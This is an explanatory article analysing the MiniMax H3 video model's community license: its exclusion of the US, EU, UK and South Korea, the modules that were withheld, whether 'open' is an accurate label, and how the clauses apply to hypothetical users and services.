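# The MiniMax H3 license and its exclusion of the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea

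## What did MiniMax release, and is it open source?

MiniMax H3 is a video-generation model from MiniMax, an artificial intelligence company in Shanghai. MiniMax announced it at the end of July 2026. On 3 August it put the core of the model on Hugging Face, an American website where developers share AI models, for anyone to download. Its license, the MiniMax H3 Community License Agreement (the H3 license), grants no rights in the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea or the United States. MiniMax had promoted H3 as an open model, and much of the dispute about the license has been over whether H3 can still be called open.

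### What H3 does and how good it is

H3 takes text, images, video clips and sound in almost any mix and generates a clip of 4 to 15 seconds with stereo sound, at up to 2K resolution. In its launch post, MiniMax describes a prompt that takes the camera movement from one video, the character from a picture and the singing from an audio file. Earlier systems tended to use separate models for tasks such as animating a still picture, editing and copying a style. MiniMax trained H3 on all of these tasks together, using ordinary language to describe how the inputs relate to the result. Its central network has 33 billion parameters, the numbers set during training.

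H3 ranked near the top of its field on release. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, gives video generators chess-style Elo scores based on people's choices between pairs of clips. On 3 August the Chinese technology site 智东西 reported in *又一国产模型重磅开源！有声视频编辑全球第一，16家芯片及平台首日适配* (2026) that H3 scored 1,130 for editing video with sound, ranking first ahead of Gemini Omni Flash, HappyHorse-1.0 and Wan 2.7. In the site's own trial, mountains and meadows looked convincing, but a temple in the same aerial shot still looked AI-made. The Decoder reports in *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI video ranking* that Artificial Analysis placed H3 second for video from text and third for video from a still image. 钛媒体 reported in *MiniMax H3 登顶开源社区第一* on 5 August that H3 led the still-image category on Arena, a different leaderboard.

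These rankings all date from the first week of August, so they are poor evidence of how H3 ranks in December. ByteDance released a rival, Seedance 2.5, on the same day that MiniMax released the H3 weights, and it makes clips twice as long as H3's. MiniMax has not replaced H3. On 11 November it still listed H3 as its video model, and it had just built an image generator, H3-Image, on top of it.

### Weights, hosted access and the need for a license

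A model's weights are its trained parameters, stored as files. Anyone who has the files can run the model on their own machine, train it further and share copies. "Open weights" are weights that the public can download, whatever the license allows people to do with them. The alternative is a hosted API, where the model stays on the provider's servers and the user sends a request over the internet and gets back a finished video.

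MiniMax offers H3 both as downloadable weights and through a hosted API, and the H3 license governs only the weights. The API is available worldwide, including in the four excluded territories, according to MiniMax's *Q&A About License*. A provider can check every request that reaches its servers, and H3's model card (the technical description that accompanies a release) describes an automated filter for the text, images and video that users submit. Someone running the weights on their own hardware can leave such a filter out.

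Downloading a model's weights means copying them, and copyright law generally reserves copying, altering and redistributing a work to its owner. Posting the files publicly does not by itself give those rights to others. A license grants them on whatever conditions the owner sets, and where it grants nothing, a person is in roughly the same position as someone who found the files with no license attached. This assumes that copyright can protect weights, which is contested because a training process, not a human author, produces the numbers. Users of the hosted API never copy the model, so a service contract is enough for them.

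### The dates

Accounts of the release often treat three events as one. The first was the announcement. 凤凰网科技's *MiniMax发布全模态生成模型H3* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal ifeng, dates it to 31 July. The report was published at 13:19 Beijing time, when it was still the evening of 30 July on the American west coast, which is probably why some accounts give the earlier date. MiniMax had not yet released any weights, but its launch post promised them "in the coming days".

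The license is dated 2 August. The weights followed on 3 August, when the business news service 第一财经 reported the formal release at 10:55 a.m. Beijing time in *通用视频模型MiniMax H3正式开源* (2026).

The license is dated 2 August, so the common statement that MiniMax issued it in July is wrong. In July, MiniMax had released a product and a price list and promised an open release. The difference is only a few days, but the first round of publicity came entirely before the license. 雷峰网's *比 Seedance 便宜七成的模型，宣布开源*, published on the evening of 31 July, said that a flagship video model was now available to everyone, whereas the license excludes the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

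### What people can download, and what stayed behind

The complete H3 system has three modules, and MiniMax released one of them. A request to the full system passes through all three:

1. H3-Context-IR reads the user's prompt and reference material and rewrites them as a detailed script.
2. H3-Base turns the script into a clip with sound, 768 pixels on the shorter side.
3. H3-Regenerate-2K feeds that clip back into the model along with the original material, and the model generates it afresh at 2K. Because the original material is still in view, small lettering and fine detail can be recovered from it, where ordinary upscaling has to guess.

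The downloadable part, H3-Base, comes as two checkpoints, or saved versions of the trained model. One, FL2VA, works from text alone or from a first or last frame. The other, Ref2VA, takes up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips as reference material, with a limit of twelve files in total. Each checkpoint includes the parts needed to run it, among them a text encoder that MiniMax took whole from another model, Qwen3-VL-32B. Atlas Cloud, a company that sells hosted access to models, puts the full-precision download at 123.6 gigabytes and the smallest working set at 42.5 gigabytes. It says a 12-gigabyte graphics card is enough if some of the data is held outside the card.

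The model card describes the first module, H3-Context-IR, as critical to the quality of the result. In one example on the card, the module produces a script for a ten-second scene on the bridge of a starship, specifying the captain's age and uniform, a cut to her face at four and a half seconds, the hum of the life-support system and a French horn in the score. MiniMax says it withheld the module because it depends on several hosted models and services. Downloaders can either pay for the step through the API or follow a published guide to build their own. MiniMax says it has not released H3-Regenerate-2K because the system is complex, and promises to release it once it is ready.

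H3, known as the first open model to top a video ranking, already had its score of 1,130 on the day the weights came out. The people who voted for it were therefore almost certainly looking at clips from MiniMax's own servers, where all three modules were available. A downloader who wants to match the official 2K output has to send the work through MiniMax's API twice, once before and once after the local step.

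As of August, the release also lacked the code for sparse attention and the undistilled weights. Sparse attention reduces the computation needed for long sequences by skipping most comparisons between their parts, and its code was to come in a later update. The public checkpoints are distilled. Video generators of this kind normally run twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerate the difference so that the result follows the prompt more closely. Distillation trains the model to achieve this in a single run. That makes it faster, but developers who want to train a model further often prefer the undistilled original. MiniMax states on the model card that it releases "the complete model weights" to support such work. However, Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing* (2026), a help page dated 1 September from the company behind the popular ComfyUI software, lists the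 undistilled weights as a benefit of the top tier of paid license.

It is unclear whether MiniMax had released the two missing modules by December, though it had promised only one of them, H3-Regenerate-2K. A copy of the model card from 19 August still lists both as running on the company's servers. Nine days later, a Comfy blog post described "2K video with native stereo audio, running locally", which taken literally would mean that the third module had been released. But the post mentions no such release and its purpose is to sell licenses, so the phrase is more likely loose wording. H3-Image, released in November, is a separate model under its own license and does not replace either missing module.

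### Whether "open" is the right word

The Open Source Initiative, an American nonprofit, maintains the definition of "open source" that most of the software world accepts. The fifth of its ten criteria reads: "The license must not discriminate against any person or group of persons." The H3 license defines its Excluded Territories as the EU, the UK, South Korea and the US, in a line that the Hugging Face user Shinku quoted soon after release in *People in the United States of America can't use this model*. A developer in Osaka therefore gets rights under the license that a developer in Lyon with the same plans does not.

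The Open Source Initiative's commentary on the fifth criterion shows that the criterion applies even when a license excludes places rather than people. Some countries restrict software exports, and a license may warn users of those laws and remind them to obey, but it "may not incorporate such restrictions itself". MiniMax says it excluded these places because of unsettled regulation and a copyright lawsuit, and that the limit is temporary. Neither point would matter under the definition, even if both are sincere.

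People in the four territories can apply to MiniMax for separate permission, but the seventh criterion requires that the rights apply to everyone who receives the program, without an additional license. Even without the territorial exclusions, the H3 license would have trouble meeting the sixth criterion, which forbids discrimination against fields of endeavor, including business. The Decoder reports that only companies with less than $20 million in revenue may use H3 commercially, and according to Atlas Cloud, larger companies need separate written authorization.

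H3 also doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's separate definition for AI, published in 2024. Some people think the software definition fits AI models badly, since weights are not source code. The AI definition requires that anyone be able to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and that developers describe their training data in detail. In its launch post, MiniMax describes the data for H3's reference and editing tasks as "real, natural data" but doesn't give its source.

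H3 is not open source, and there is little argument to the contrary, but MiniMax has used the term. Its English model card uses the phrase "this open-source release", and the Chinese reports of 3 August all use 开源, literally "open source". The Chinese word is weaker evidence than the English one, because Chinese technology writers apply it to almost any model with downloadable weights. English-speaking vendors can use the term just as loosely. Atlas Cloud, for example, refers to "open source weights" a few lines away from its description of the excluded countries.

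Whether H3 counts as "open weights" is harder to settle. In a comment under MiniMax's Q&A on Hugging Face, one developer complained that the company had promoted H3 heavily as an open-weight release without saying that a large part of the community it was courting could not legally run it. The developer wrote that weights anyone can reach "are not meaningfully open" if many of the people they were advertised to may not use them. The developer seems mostly right that MiniMax did not disclose the restrictions at launch. The launch post has "An Open Model" in its title, and its only hint of a limit is a clause saying that the release would be "subject to applicable laws and regulations", which gave readers no way to tell that four territories were excluded. MiniMax published its Q&A later, and in it promises to announce future changes to the license openly.

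On the word itself the developer is on weaker ground. "Open weights" came into use largely because so many downloadable models carried licenses that fell short of open source, and people needed a name for them that promised less. Meta's Llama models are the best-known case. Meta withheld the rights to some of them from people and companies in the EU, and they still pass for open weights. Comfy uses the term in this bare sense when it writes that open weights "mean anyone can download H3 and start creating". (Comfy sells commercial licenses for H3, and its sentence passes over the excluded territories altogether.)

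Developers can fine-tune H3 on their own footage and run it with no connection to MiniMax, which nobody can do with a closed model like Seedance 2.5. MiniMax made the same comparison at launch, arguing that closed models had dominated video generation and slowed it down. According to 智东西, sixteen chipmakers, platforms and software projects supported H3 from the first day, including the American companies AMD, Intel and Hugging Face.

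In August, The Batch, the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, ran the headline *Minimax's State-of-the-Art Video Model Is Only Minimally Open* and pointed to "unexpected restrictions" in the license of the free download. "Minimally open" seems about right. "Open weights" is accurate for H3 if it means only that the files are public, but it will mislead readers in the four excluded territories who take it to mean they have permission to use the model. MiniMax's November announcement of H3-Image uses the narrower term "open-weight" throughout.

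## Whom and what does the license cover?

The H3 license grants or withholds rights according to where someone uses the model. The clauses that readers have quoted list the acts of using, reproducing, modifying, distributing and displaying. They do not mention nationality, residence or place of incorporation, and they do not define "deployment" or "hosting".

These answers rest on a second-hand reading of the license. Most of the quotations come from two Atlas Cloud guides, *MiniMax H3 Open Source Weights*, which the company checked on 3 August 2026, and *MiniMax H3 Commercial Use License*, which describes the text as of 5 August. Atlas Cloud sells hosted access to H3, so it benefits when the license for the weights looks restrictive. Its quotations still seem reliable, because its wording for the Excluded Territories is identical to the line that Shinku copied out on Hugging Face.

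A bigger problem is that Atlas Cloud cites only four of the at least eleven numbered definitions in section I of the license: Applicable Territory (I.3), Excluded Territories (I.5), the model (I.6) and an item dealing with Outputs (I.11). The others could include a definition of hosting or of the user.

### The licensor

Atlas Cloud identifies the licensor as Nanonoble Pte. Ltd. The suffix usually denotes a private company in Singapore. MiniMax also uses Nanonoble for other business outside mainland China. Under MiniMax's subscription terms, paying subscribers contract with Nanonoble, and in a training-data summary for the EU dated 22 July, MiniMax (2026) names Nanonoble as the provider of another model, M3.

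Investors can buy shares in MiniMax Group Inc., not in Nanonoble. MiniMax Group is a Cayman Islands company with a Hong Kong stock code, and it issued MiniMax's *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026). Customers of the hosted platform in mainland China deal with a third company, 上海稀宇科技有限公司 of Shanghai, under MiniMax's *最终用户许可协议（EULA）*.

Section III.4 requires every redistributed copy to carry a notice, which nanguoyu reproduces in *MiniMax-H3-minirun*, a repackaged version of H3 for Macs and iPhones. The notice includes the words "Copyright © 2026 MiniMax" and does not mention Nanonoble, so it is slightly unclear whether Nanonoble has the right to grant the license. The license may well define "MiniMax" to mean Nanonoble and its affiliates, which would settle the question. For an ordinary downloader it hardly matters, because MiniMax posted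 the files itself and would struggle to argue that its own affiliate had no right to license them. A company negotiating a formal license has more reason to ask which entity is signing.

### The licensee and third parties

MiniMax calls the user "the Licensee" in H3's model card, but Atlas Cloud does not quote the definition of that term. The closest guide is the license for M2.5, a model MiniMax released in February. In that license, MiniMax (2026) defined the licensee as "you, or your employer or any other person or entity" on whose behalf you accept the agreement. The person accepting had to be old enough to consent and have authority to bind the employer. If the H3 license follows that pattern, an engineer with such authority who downloads the weights for work binds the whole company to its terms.

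That is a guess based on a related document, and MiniMax's licenses differ considerably. An early MiniMax license granted rights worldwide. For its M2.7 model, MiniMax (2026) allowed non-commercial use on permissive terms and required written authorization for commercial use. The H3 license allows free commercial use for smaller companies but has a territorial limit.

According to Atlas Cloud, section III.1 requires the licensee to give a copy of the agreement to any third party who receives H3 or uses the licensee's related products. Section V.2 also requires the licensee to bind every downstream user to the protections in section V and in Exhibit A, the license's list of prohibited uses.

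A startup in Singapore that runs the weights on its own servers and sells video generation to the public, for example, has to write those protections into its terms of service. Its customers then owe duties to the startup, even though they have no agreement with Nanonoble. The ban on use outside the Applicable Territory appears in section V and again as the first prohibited use in Exhibit A, so a customer in Berlin would presumably find it in the startup's terms.

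It is unclear whether another company in the licensee's corporate group counts as a third party. If the Singapore startup sends the weights to its subsidiary in Tokyo, that could be internal copying, or it could be distribution to a third party, which would require including a copy of the agreement and the notice. This uncertainty doesn't matter for a subsidiary in Frankfurt, because the files would be in an excluded territory either way.

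### The model and the "MiniMax H3 Works"

Section I.6 defines the model as the video generator "together with its software and algorithms, including trained model weights", in the form released on Hugging Face. That wording covers H3-Base but not H3-Context-IR or H3-Regenerate-2K, the two modules that MiniMax kept on its own servers.

A developer in Osaka, for example, who combines a local copy of H3-Base with the hosted modules to get 2K video works under two agreements. The H3 license covers the local step, and the platform's service terms cover the two hosted steps. Passing MiniMax's automated filter does not count as compliance with the license. MiniMax states in the model card that its guardrails do not change the licensee's obligations, especially those on lawful use.

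According to a note in the H3 license, the Qwen3-VL-32B text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers that the video model can use, is licensed separately under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license with no territorial limit. Developers in the excluded territories can therefore use the encoder on the same terms as anyone else, though it cannot generate video by itself. At full precision it takes up 51.5 of the 123.6 gigabytes that Atlas Cloud counts for a working set, or about two fifths of the download.

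The operative clauses mostly use a broader term, the "MiniMax H3 Works", but Atlas Cloud does not quote its definition. Judging by its use in the clauses, the term seems to cover the model and models derived from it but not Outputs, because section V.4, the territorial ban, lists the Works and "their Outputs" separately.

The scope of "software and algorithms" is also uncertain. The programmer antirez, who created the database Redis, wrote h3.c to run H3 natively on Macs with Apple chips. If a program like that contains none of MiniMax's code, it copies only a method, and copyright generally does not protect methods. As a contract, the license could still restrict what a licensee does with such a program. Someone who has never accepted the license would be in a stronger position, at least until they loaded the weights.

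### Derivative models and Outputs

A derivative model is one made by altering H3 or training it further. *英伟达团队下场！国产视频模型开源，硅谷公司上门谈授权* (江, 2026) reports that developers published more than 300 of them in a little over three weeks after the release. Two later ones came from American companies or people connected with them. Pika, a video startup, trained H3 further to generate clips in fewer steps and called the result Pika H3 Flex. A team linked to Nvidia built Open-H3-Regenerate-2K, which raises low-resolution video to 2K or 4K, much as MiniMax's withheld module does. 江 adds that the Nvidia-linked and related projects involved authorization from MiniMax. This fits the license, which gives people in the United States no right to make derivatives.

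Under section VI.1, developers own the derivative models they make, but the license still applies to those models, including its territorial limit and its duties toward downstream users.

Small add-ons are harder to classify. A LoRA is a compact file of adjustments that changes a model's behavior when loaded with it. A group called lightx2v published a LoRA that cuts H3's generation to four steps, and the developer Kijai published a tiny network that replaces H3's video decoder with a rough approximation. Both publishers used the Apache 2.0 license. nanguoyu nevertheless treats both add-ons as derivatives of the MiniMax H3 Works and concludes that the Apache and H3 licenses "apply together, not in the alternative".

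nanguoyu's reading is the cautious one, and it is probably right for the LoRA, which exists only as a set of changes to H3's own weights. The decoder is more doubtful, because a developer can train a small network to imitate a larger one without copying any of its weights. In practice little depends on the answer. Neither add-on does anything useful without H3, so a person who may not run H3 gains nothing from a more generous license on the accessory.

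Atlas Cloud reads section I.11 to mean that Outputs, the video and audio H3 generates, are not derivative models. If they were, a studio might have to treat a finished advertisement as a modified copy of the model, attach the license to it and mark it as altered. MiniMax claims no rights over Outputs and leaves responsibility for them with the licensee and the licensee's users (section VI.4). The license still restricts Outputs through its territorial ban, which explicitly covers them.

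H3's clips are not derivatives, but that does not settle whether a model trained on them is one. The question is less urgent because Section V.3 forbids using H3 or its Outputs to improve any other AI model.

### Whether the line follows people or places

The Applicable Territory is the whole world except the Excluded Territories. The exclusion covers 30 countries, since the EU has 27 members, although Atlas Cloud counts "4 countries" in its headline. Norway, Iceland and Switzerland are not in the EU, so they are part of the Applicable Territory. The definition names the excluded territories but does not define their boundaries. It does not mention Puerto Rico, a US territory that is not a state, or Jersey, a British dependency that is not part of the United Kingdom.

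Readers have replaced this test with four others. On 3 August, 凤凰网科技 carried a headline saying that H3 bars Americans (美国人), which is a test of nationality. Atlas Cloud opens its guide with an invented scenario in which a client's lawyer rejects a video because "we are a US entity", a test of incorporation. Ryan Lee, MiniMax's developer relations lead, wrote of "US-based persons" and "persons based in these regions", which sounds like a test of residence. Atlas Cloud's guide also warns against running H3 on a server in Frankfurt, which is a test of the machine's location.

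The quoted text supports none of the first three. Section V.4 forbids the listed acts "outside the Applicable Territory", so it looks to where the act happens. Some cases then come out clearly and others do not:

- An American living in Tokyo who runs H3 on a computer there is inside the Applicable Territory.
- A Japanese developer who takes a laptop to London and runs H3 in a hotel room is outside it.
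- A US company whose Singapore office runs H3 on a Singapore server appears to be inside, provided the work and the clips stay out of the four territories.
- A developer in Lyon who rents a server in Tokyo could fall on either side. The machine doing the work is in Japan and the person directing it is in France.

The developer in Lyon presumably wants to see the finished clip. Once the clip reaches France, an Output is in the EU, and the ban on Outputs would apply even if running the model in Tokyo was allowed.

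MiniMax's informal wording and the license text differ on the US company in Singapore. Lee's remarks were probably a loose description of who will usually need permission, since most people who want to run H3 in the United States are based there. The license text should prevail over a forum reply. However, Atlas Cloud quotes the definitions only in part, and the full definition of the licensee could change the answer for a company relying on this difference.

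### Deployment and hosting

MiniMax repeatedly uses the word "deploy" in its Q&A about the license, but section V.4 does not include it in its list of acts. This makes no difference to someone running H3 privately, because putting the files on a server reproduces them and generating a video uses them.

The missing definition matters more for a company that serves other people. If the Singapore startup accepts a request from Berlin, its weights never leave Singapore, so it is hard to say that the startup has distributed them in Germany. Whether it has "used" H3 there is arguable. The startup would still be delivering an Output into the EU and serving a customer whom it has to bind to the territorial ban, so the missing definition is unlikely to give it a safe way to sell there. MiniMax addressed hosting in its M2.7 license, where the definition of commercial use mentions both deployment and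 hosted environments.

The quoted parts of the license don't define "use", "display" or "distribute" either. It is unclear, for example, where distribution happens when a developer in Osaka uploads a derivative model to Hugging Face, an American site accessible from almost anywhere.

### How a person becomes bound

According to Atlas Cloud, someone who has never downloaded a checkpoint has never accepted the license, but it does not quote an acceptance clause. Licenses of this type commonly treat conduct as agreement. Under NVIDIA's Open Model Agreement of April 2026, for example, anyone who uses, reproduces, modifies or distributes the model agrees to the terms by doing so, with no signature or click (NVIDIA, 2026).

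If copyright protects weights at all, it leads to the same result. A person who downloads the weights in Osaka would then need permission to copy them, and only the license gives that permission, subject to all its conditions.

nanguoyu includes the full license text with the repackaged model, but some people may get the files from elsewhere without seeing the terms. The Hugging Face user cusiman posted a 385-gigabyte duplicate of Comfy's version with no license file, although a tag on the page names the license. Someone who downloaded that copy could argue that they never agreed to the contractual promises, such as covering MiniMax's losses if a third party sues, but this argument would not give them a right to copy the model.

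The license grants nothing to people inside the Excluded Territories, and Hong Kong law, which governs the agreement, generally enforces a promise only when the other side has given something in return. It is therefore doubtful that a developer who downloads the weights in Lyon becomes a licensee. MiniMax would more naturally accuse that developer of unlicensed copying than of breach of contract. Under Section II, people in these territories can request a separate license, and anyone who obtains one is bound by that agreement.

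### Why users of a hosted API are not parties

Customers of MiniMax's API never copy the weights, so they enter a service contract instead of the H3 license. Under MiniMax's subscription terms, for example, customers agree by clicking to accept or by using the paid service. Atlas Cloud notes that MiniMax's platform terms provide for customers who choose the United States as their service region. Paid APIs from MiniMax's official partners are also available worldwide, according to 박 (2026) in *中 미니맥스, 최신 영상 AI 모델 'H3' 韓·美·EU 사용 제한*, published by the Korean news site iNews24.

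The qualification "official partners" is important because users of services such as Comfy's and Atlas Cloud's depend on the provider's arrangement with MiniMax. Comfy tells its cloud customers that their subscription already includes commercial rights. Atlas Cloud offers H3 only at 2K, which depends on a module that MiniMax had not released in August, so Atlas Cloud was almost certainly passing its customers' requests to MiniMax.

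If a service runs the downloaded weights under the H3 license alone, its customers are still not parties to the license, but its operator is and must pass the restrictions on to them. So two websites can offer what looks like the same H3 API, but perhaps only one is free to serve a customer in Berlin.

### Changes to the text since 2 August

MiniMax appears not to have amended the H3 license since it took effect on 2 August 2026. The evidence is mostly a lack of reported changes. MiniMax had promised to make any change openly, and no announcement of one has surfaced. Atlas Cloud promised to update its guide if the text changed, and the guide still describes the version of 5 August.

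By 1 September Comfy was selling commercial licenses for H3 "globally", but each of those is a separate agreement that does not change the public license. On 10 November MiniMax released H3-Image under a separate license that excludes the same four territories, according to EconoTimes' *MiniMax H3-Image License Restricts Use Across Four Markets* (2026). That exclusion makes it unlikely that MiniMax had quietly opened H3 to those territories by then.

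Hugging Face keeps a history of every file in a repository, so anyone can check for unannounced changes to the license. nanguoyu copied the license from revision 6818f6c, and that copy can be compared with the current text.

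## What does the license prohibit in the four territories?

The H3 license grants permission only for the Applicable Territory, which excludes the United States, the EU, the UK and South Korea, so it gives nobody the right to run, copy or alter H3 in those places. Section V.4 also prohibits licensees from doing any of these things there, and from using or showing H3's Outputs there.

Press coverage focused on the lack of permission to use H3 in the four territories. *The AI Engineering Skills Map* (2026), The Batch's issue of 14 August, summarized the restriction as a requirement that users there apply to MiniMax before using the model on the same terms as everyone else. 박 similarly told Korean readers that users in most countries need only the public license, while those in the four territories need separate approval. Both summaries are fair for someone in Seoul who wants to run the model,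 but they would mislead a studio in Singapore that is allowed to run it and plans to sell the resulting videos in Germany.

### The limit on permission

The limit comes from the definition of the Applicable Territory in section I.3. Atlas Cloud found the list of excluded places on the tenth line of the license file, well before the rules on commercial use. Its two guides remain the main source for the wording of the clauses.

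None of the clauses that Atlas Cloud quotes makes an exception for private, academic or unpaid use. The $20 million revenue threshold doesn't exempt small companies in the four territories either, because it only determines whether someone who already has rights under the license needs further authorization. A design shop in Lyon that earns $300,000 a year is far below the threshold but has no rights under the license.

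The missing grant does not by itself make anything illegal. It leaves a person in Texas where copyright law had already put them.

### Section V.4 and Exhibit A

Section V.4 covers what a licensee does outside the Applicable Territory. It forbids the licensee to "use, reproduce, modify, distribute, or display" the MiniMax H3 Works there, and it applies the same ban to the "Outputs or results" of those Works. Both Atlas Cloud guides quote the clause in the same words. Exhibit A opens with the same ban.

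The license probably repeats the territorial ban in Exhibit A so that it reaches customers who never see section V. Licensees must bind their own users to Exhibit A, and online services commonly copy such lists into their acceptable-use rules, so these customers are likely to see the ban as the first item on the list.

Section V.4 mostly affects people outside the four territories, because it works as a promise by licensees and binds only them. A developer in Lyon probably never becomes a licensee. V.4 limits what licensees elsewhere, such as a developer in Osaka or a studio in Singapore, can do with their rights under the license.

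### Having no permission and breaking a promise

MiniMax could object to a use in the four territories as copyright infringement or as breach of contract. It could bring a copyright claim against anyone who copies the weights, including someone who has never seen the license, but only for acts that copyright reserves to the owner. The law of the country where the copying happened would generally govern that claim. MiniMax could bring a contract claim only against someone who had agreed to the license, but a contract can forbid acts that copyright law doesn't restrict. Section IX sends disputes under the license exclusively to the courts of Hong Kong, under Hong Kong law.

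Suppose a developer from Osaka takes a laptop with H3 on it to London:

- If she runs the model in her hotel room, she does so without permission and also breaks her promise.
- If a British friend copies the files from her laptop, the friend has made no promise to MiniMax. MiniMax's complaint against the friend would be about copyright alone.
- If she shows the friend a clip that she made at home in Osaka, nobody has copied the model in London. She has still displayed an Output in the UK, so she has broken her promise.

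It is less clear whether V.4 is only a promise or also a condition of the permission. If it is a condition, a Singapore studio that shows one clip in Berlin could lose its right to run H3 in Singapore, and anything it generated afterward would be unlicensed copying. The words "may not" read more naturally as a promise. A termination clause could have the same effect, but Atlas Cloud does not quote one.

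### Why the ban on Outputs reaches further

A ban on running H3 in Germany affects only people who have the weights there or control them from there, but the ban on Outputs applies to every clip a licensee makes, anywhere in the world.

Software licenses rarely restrict the use of a program's output. The GNU General Public License, one of the best-known open-source licenses, is strict about copies of the program itself. But in the copy included in ccBitTorrent's documentation, "the act of running the Program is not restricted", and the license covers a program's output only if the output is itself a work based on the program. Someone who edits a photograph with GPL software can therefore exhibit it wherever they like.

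The H3 license starts from a similar position, since MiniMax claims no rights over Outputs. A broadcaster who airs an H3 clip in Berlin therefore copies nothing that MiniMax says it owns, and needs no permission from MiniMax to do so. Only the licensee's promise stands in the way, and the broadcaster never made it. (A court might also decline to enforce such a promise.)

The quoted clause sets no time limit, so a clip that a studio made lawfully in August 2026 is still subject to the ban years later, even if the studio has deleted the model.

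The public internet is a bigger difficulty. A developer in Osaka who posts a clip on an ordinary video site also makes it available in Paris and Chicago. On a literal reading, that developer has displayed an Output outside the Applicable Territory and would have to block viewers in 30 countries to comply. MiniMax may not have intended this. In its Q&A, it justifies the exclusion by pointing out that it loses control once the weights leave its servers, and its staff's replies on Hugging Face are addressed to people who want to "deploy" the model. Neither concern has much to do with a finished clip. Still, V.4 expressly names Outputs, so it would be hard to argue from the Q&A that the clause doesn't cover them.

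The phrase "Outputs or results" is also ambiguous. "Results" may be another word for generated clips, or it could include an edited film that contains a few seconds of H3 footage. If it doesn't include such a film, the question is whether the film still counts as an Output.

None of these restrictions apply to clips made with the hosted API, so a studio that uses both the API and the weights needs to know which one produced each file. Atlas Cloud, which sells API access, suggests recording the time, the model, the clip's length and resolution, the price and the terms that applied for every delivery. The advice is sensible despite Atlas Cloud's commercial interest, because a client's lawyer in Berlin cannot tell from the video alone how it was made.

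Some clips are made with both the weights and the hosted service, as in the 2K workflow that H3's model card recommends. The hosted service produces the finished video from an Output of the weights, so the cautious assumption is that V.4 still applies to the finished video.

### How the exclusion reaches other people

A licensee who passes H3 on, or builds a service on it, has duties that extend the territorial ban to other people. The least demanding, in section III.1, is to provide a copy of the agreement. Section V.2 separately requires the licensee to bind downstream users, presumably because receiving a copy doesn't make anyone agree to it.

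Section V.5 covers the licensee's duties after users have agreed to the terms. According to Atlas Cloud, the licensee must build safeguards against abuse, test them and review them periodically. It must also suspend repeat violators and give people a way to report violations. Atlas Cloud considers this a real staffing cost, and for a small service it could well exceed the cost of writing new terms.

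Atlas Cloud paraphrases V.5 rather than quoting it, so it is unclear whether "abuse" includes using the service from one of the four territories. If "abuse" covers everything in Exhibit A, it does, because the territorial ban is the first item there. A service would then need to detect customers who repeatedly log in from places such as Paris. The usual tools are a country field at sign-up, the country of the customer's payment card and a block on network addresses from the four territories. The quoted clauses don't require any of these or specify how much checking is enough when a customer hides their location.

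Filtering harmful content would not satisfy the territorial ban. On Hugging Face, the developer of Sulpur 2, an uncensored version of another video model, asked whether they could train H3 on the same kind of material and host it on a website with filters "for legality". MiniMax did not answer directly in the discussion. Whatever content Exhibit A allows, the site would still have to turn away visitors from the four territories.

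The duties do not seem to pass to someone who receives a finished clip. Section III.1 applies to people who receive the MiniMax H3 Works or use the licensee's related products. An advertisement is probably neither a Work nor a related product, although Atlas Cloud's description of III.1 as a step in the "delivery flow" could lead an agency to attach the license to every video it delivers. If an advertisement is neither, a client in Singapore can buy a clip and show it in Berlin without breaking any promise to MiniMax. The agency that sold the clip might still have a problem if it knew where the clip was going.

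Section VI.3 also requires the licensee to defend and compensate MiniMax when a third party brings a claim over the licensee's use of H3. If a German film company sued MiniMax over a character in an advertisement shown in Berlin, the studio that generated the advertisement could have to pay for MiniMax's defense. That risk may well worry the studio more than a claim by MiniMax over the territorial ban.

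### Eight cases

The table applies the clauses to eight situations. The last column shows how firmly the quoted wording supports each result, assuming Atlas Cloud quoted it accurately. It does not measure the chance that MiniMax would take action.

| Case | Main provision | Result | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist runs H3 at home in Texas | Limit on the grant (I.3, I.5) | No permission | High |
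| A US citizen uses H3 while working in Japan | Limit on the grant (I.3) | Allowed, but the model and its clips must stay out of the four territories | High |
| A British developer shares a fine-tuned version | Limit on the grant; V.4 | No permission to train it or to share it | High |
| A US company calls the hosted API | None; the service terms apply | Allowed, including showing the clips in the US | High |
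| A German firm rents a server in Singapore | Limit on the grant; V.4 | No safe way to direct the work from Germany or bring the clips there | High that there is a problem; low on which rule the firm breaks |
| A Singapore studio's H3 advertisement runs in Berlin | V.4, on Outputs | Making it is lawful; showing it in Berlin breaks the studio's promise | High if the studio places the advertisement; low if a client does |
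| An Indian company offers H3 online to customers in France | V.4, V.2 and V.5 | The company may not serve them | High on delivering clips; low on how much checking it must do |
| A Korean researcher publishes sample clips | Limit on the grant; V.4 | Needs permission if the clips come from weights run in Korea | High on making the clips; moderate on publishing them |

### Cases that the wording settles

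The license does not permit the Texan hobbyist to download the weights or load them to generate a video, because each step makes a copy in the United States. This applies even though the hobbyist earns nothing from the videos and shows them to nobody. The license does not determine whether American copyright law would treat this private copying as infringement. The hobbyist can still generate as many clips as they like through the API.

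The US citizen in Japan has the same rights as a Japanese colleague, because the exclusion depends on where people act. But emailing a generated birthday clip to a sister in Ohio distributes an Output in the United States. Flying home for the holidays with the weights on a laptop is harder to classify because it makes no new copy, but opening the model there would be use outside the Applicable Territory. If the citizen moves back to the United States for good, they have no rights under the license there.

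The British developer has no permission at any stage, because downloading H3 reproduces it, fine-tuning modifies it and uploading the new version distributes it, all in the UK. Section VI.1 lets developers own the derivative models they make, but owning the changes doesn't give them a right to use the underlying model. The commercial licenses that Comfy resells cover fine-tuning but not sublicensing the model, so a developer who bought one would still need to ask whether it allowed publishing the result.

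It is unclear what happens to someone in Japan who downloads the British version. MiniMax permits people in Japan to use H3, but it never permitted anyone to make this derivative. The user in Japan would be safer training their own version or getting one from a developer who had the right to make it.

A US company that calls the API needs no rights under the H3 license. MiniMax's *Terms of Service* cover its APIs and other products, and customers accept them by creating an account or using a service. Atlas Cloud points out that the platform terms have special provisions for export-controlled military information and protected health data when a customer selects the United States as its service region.

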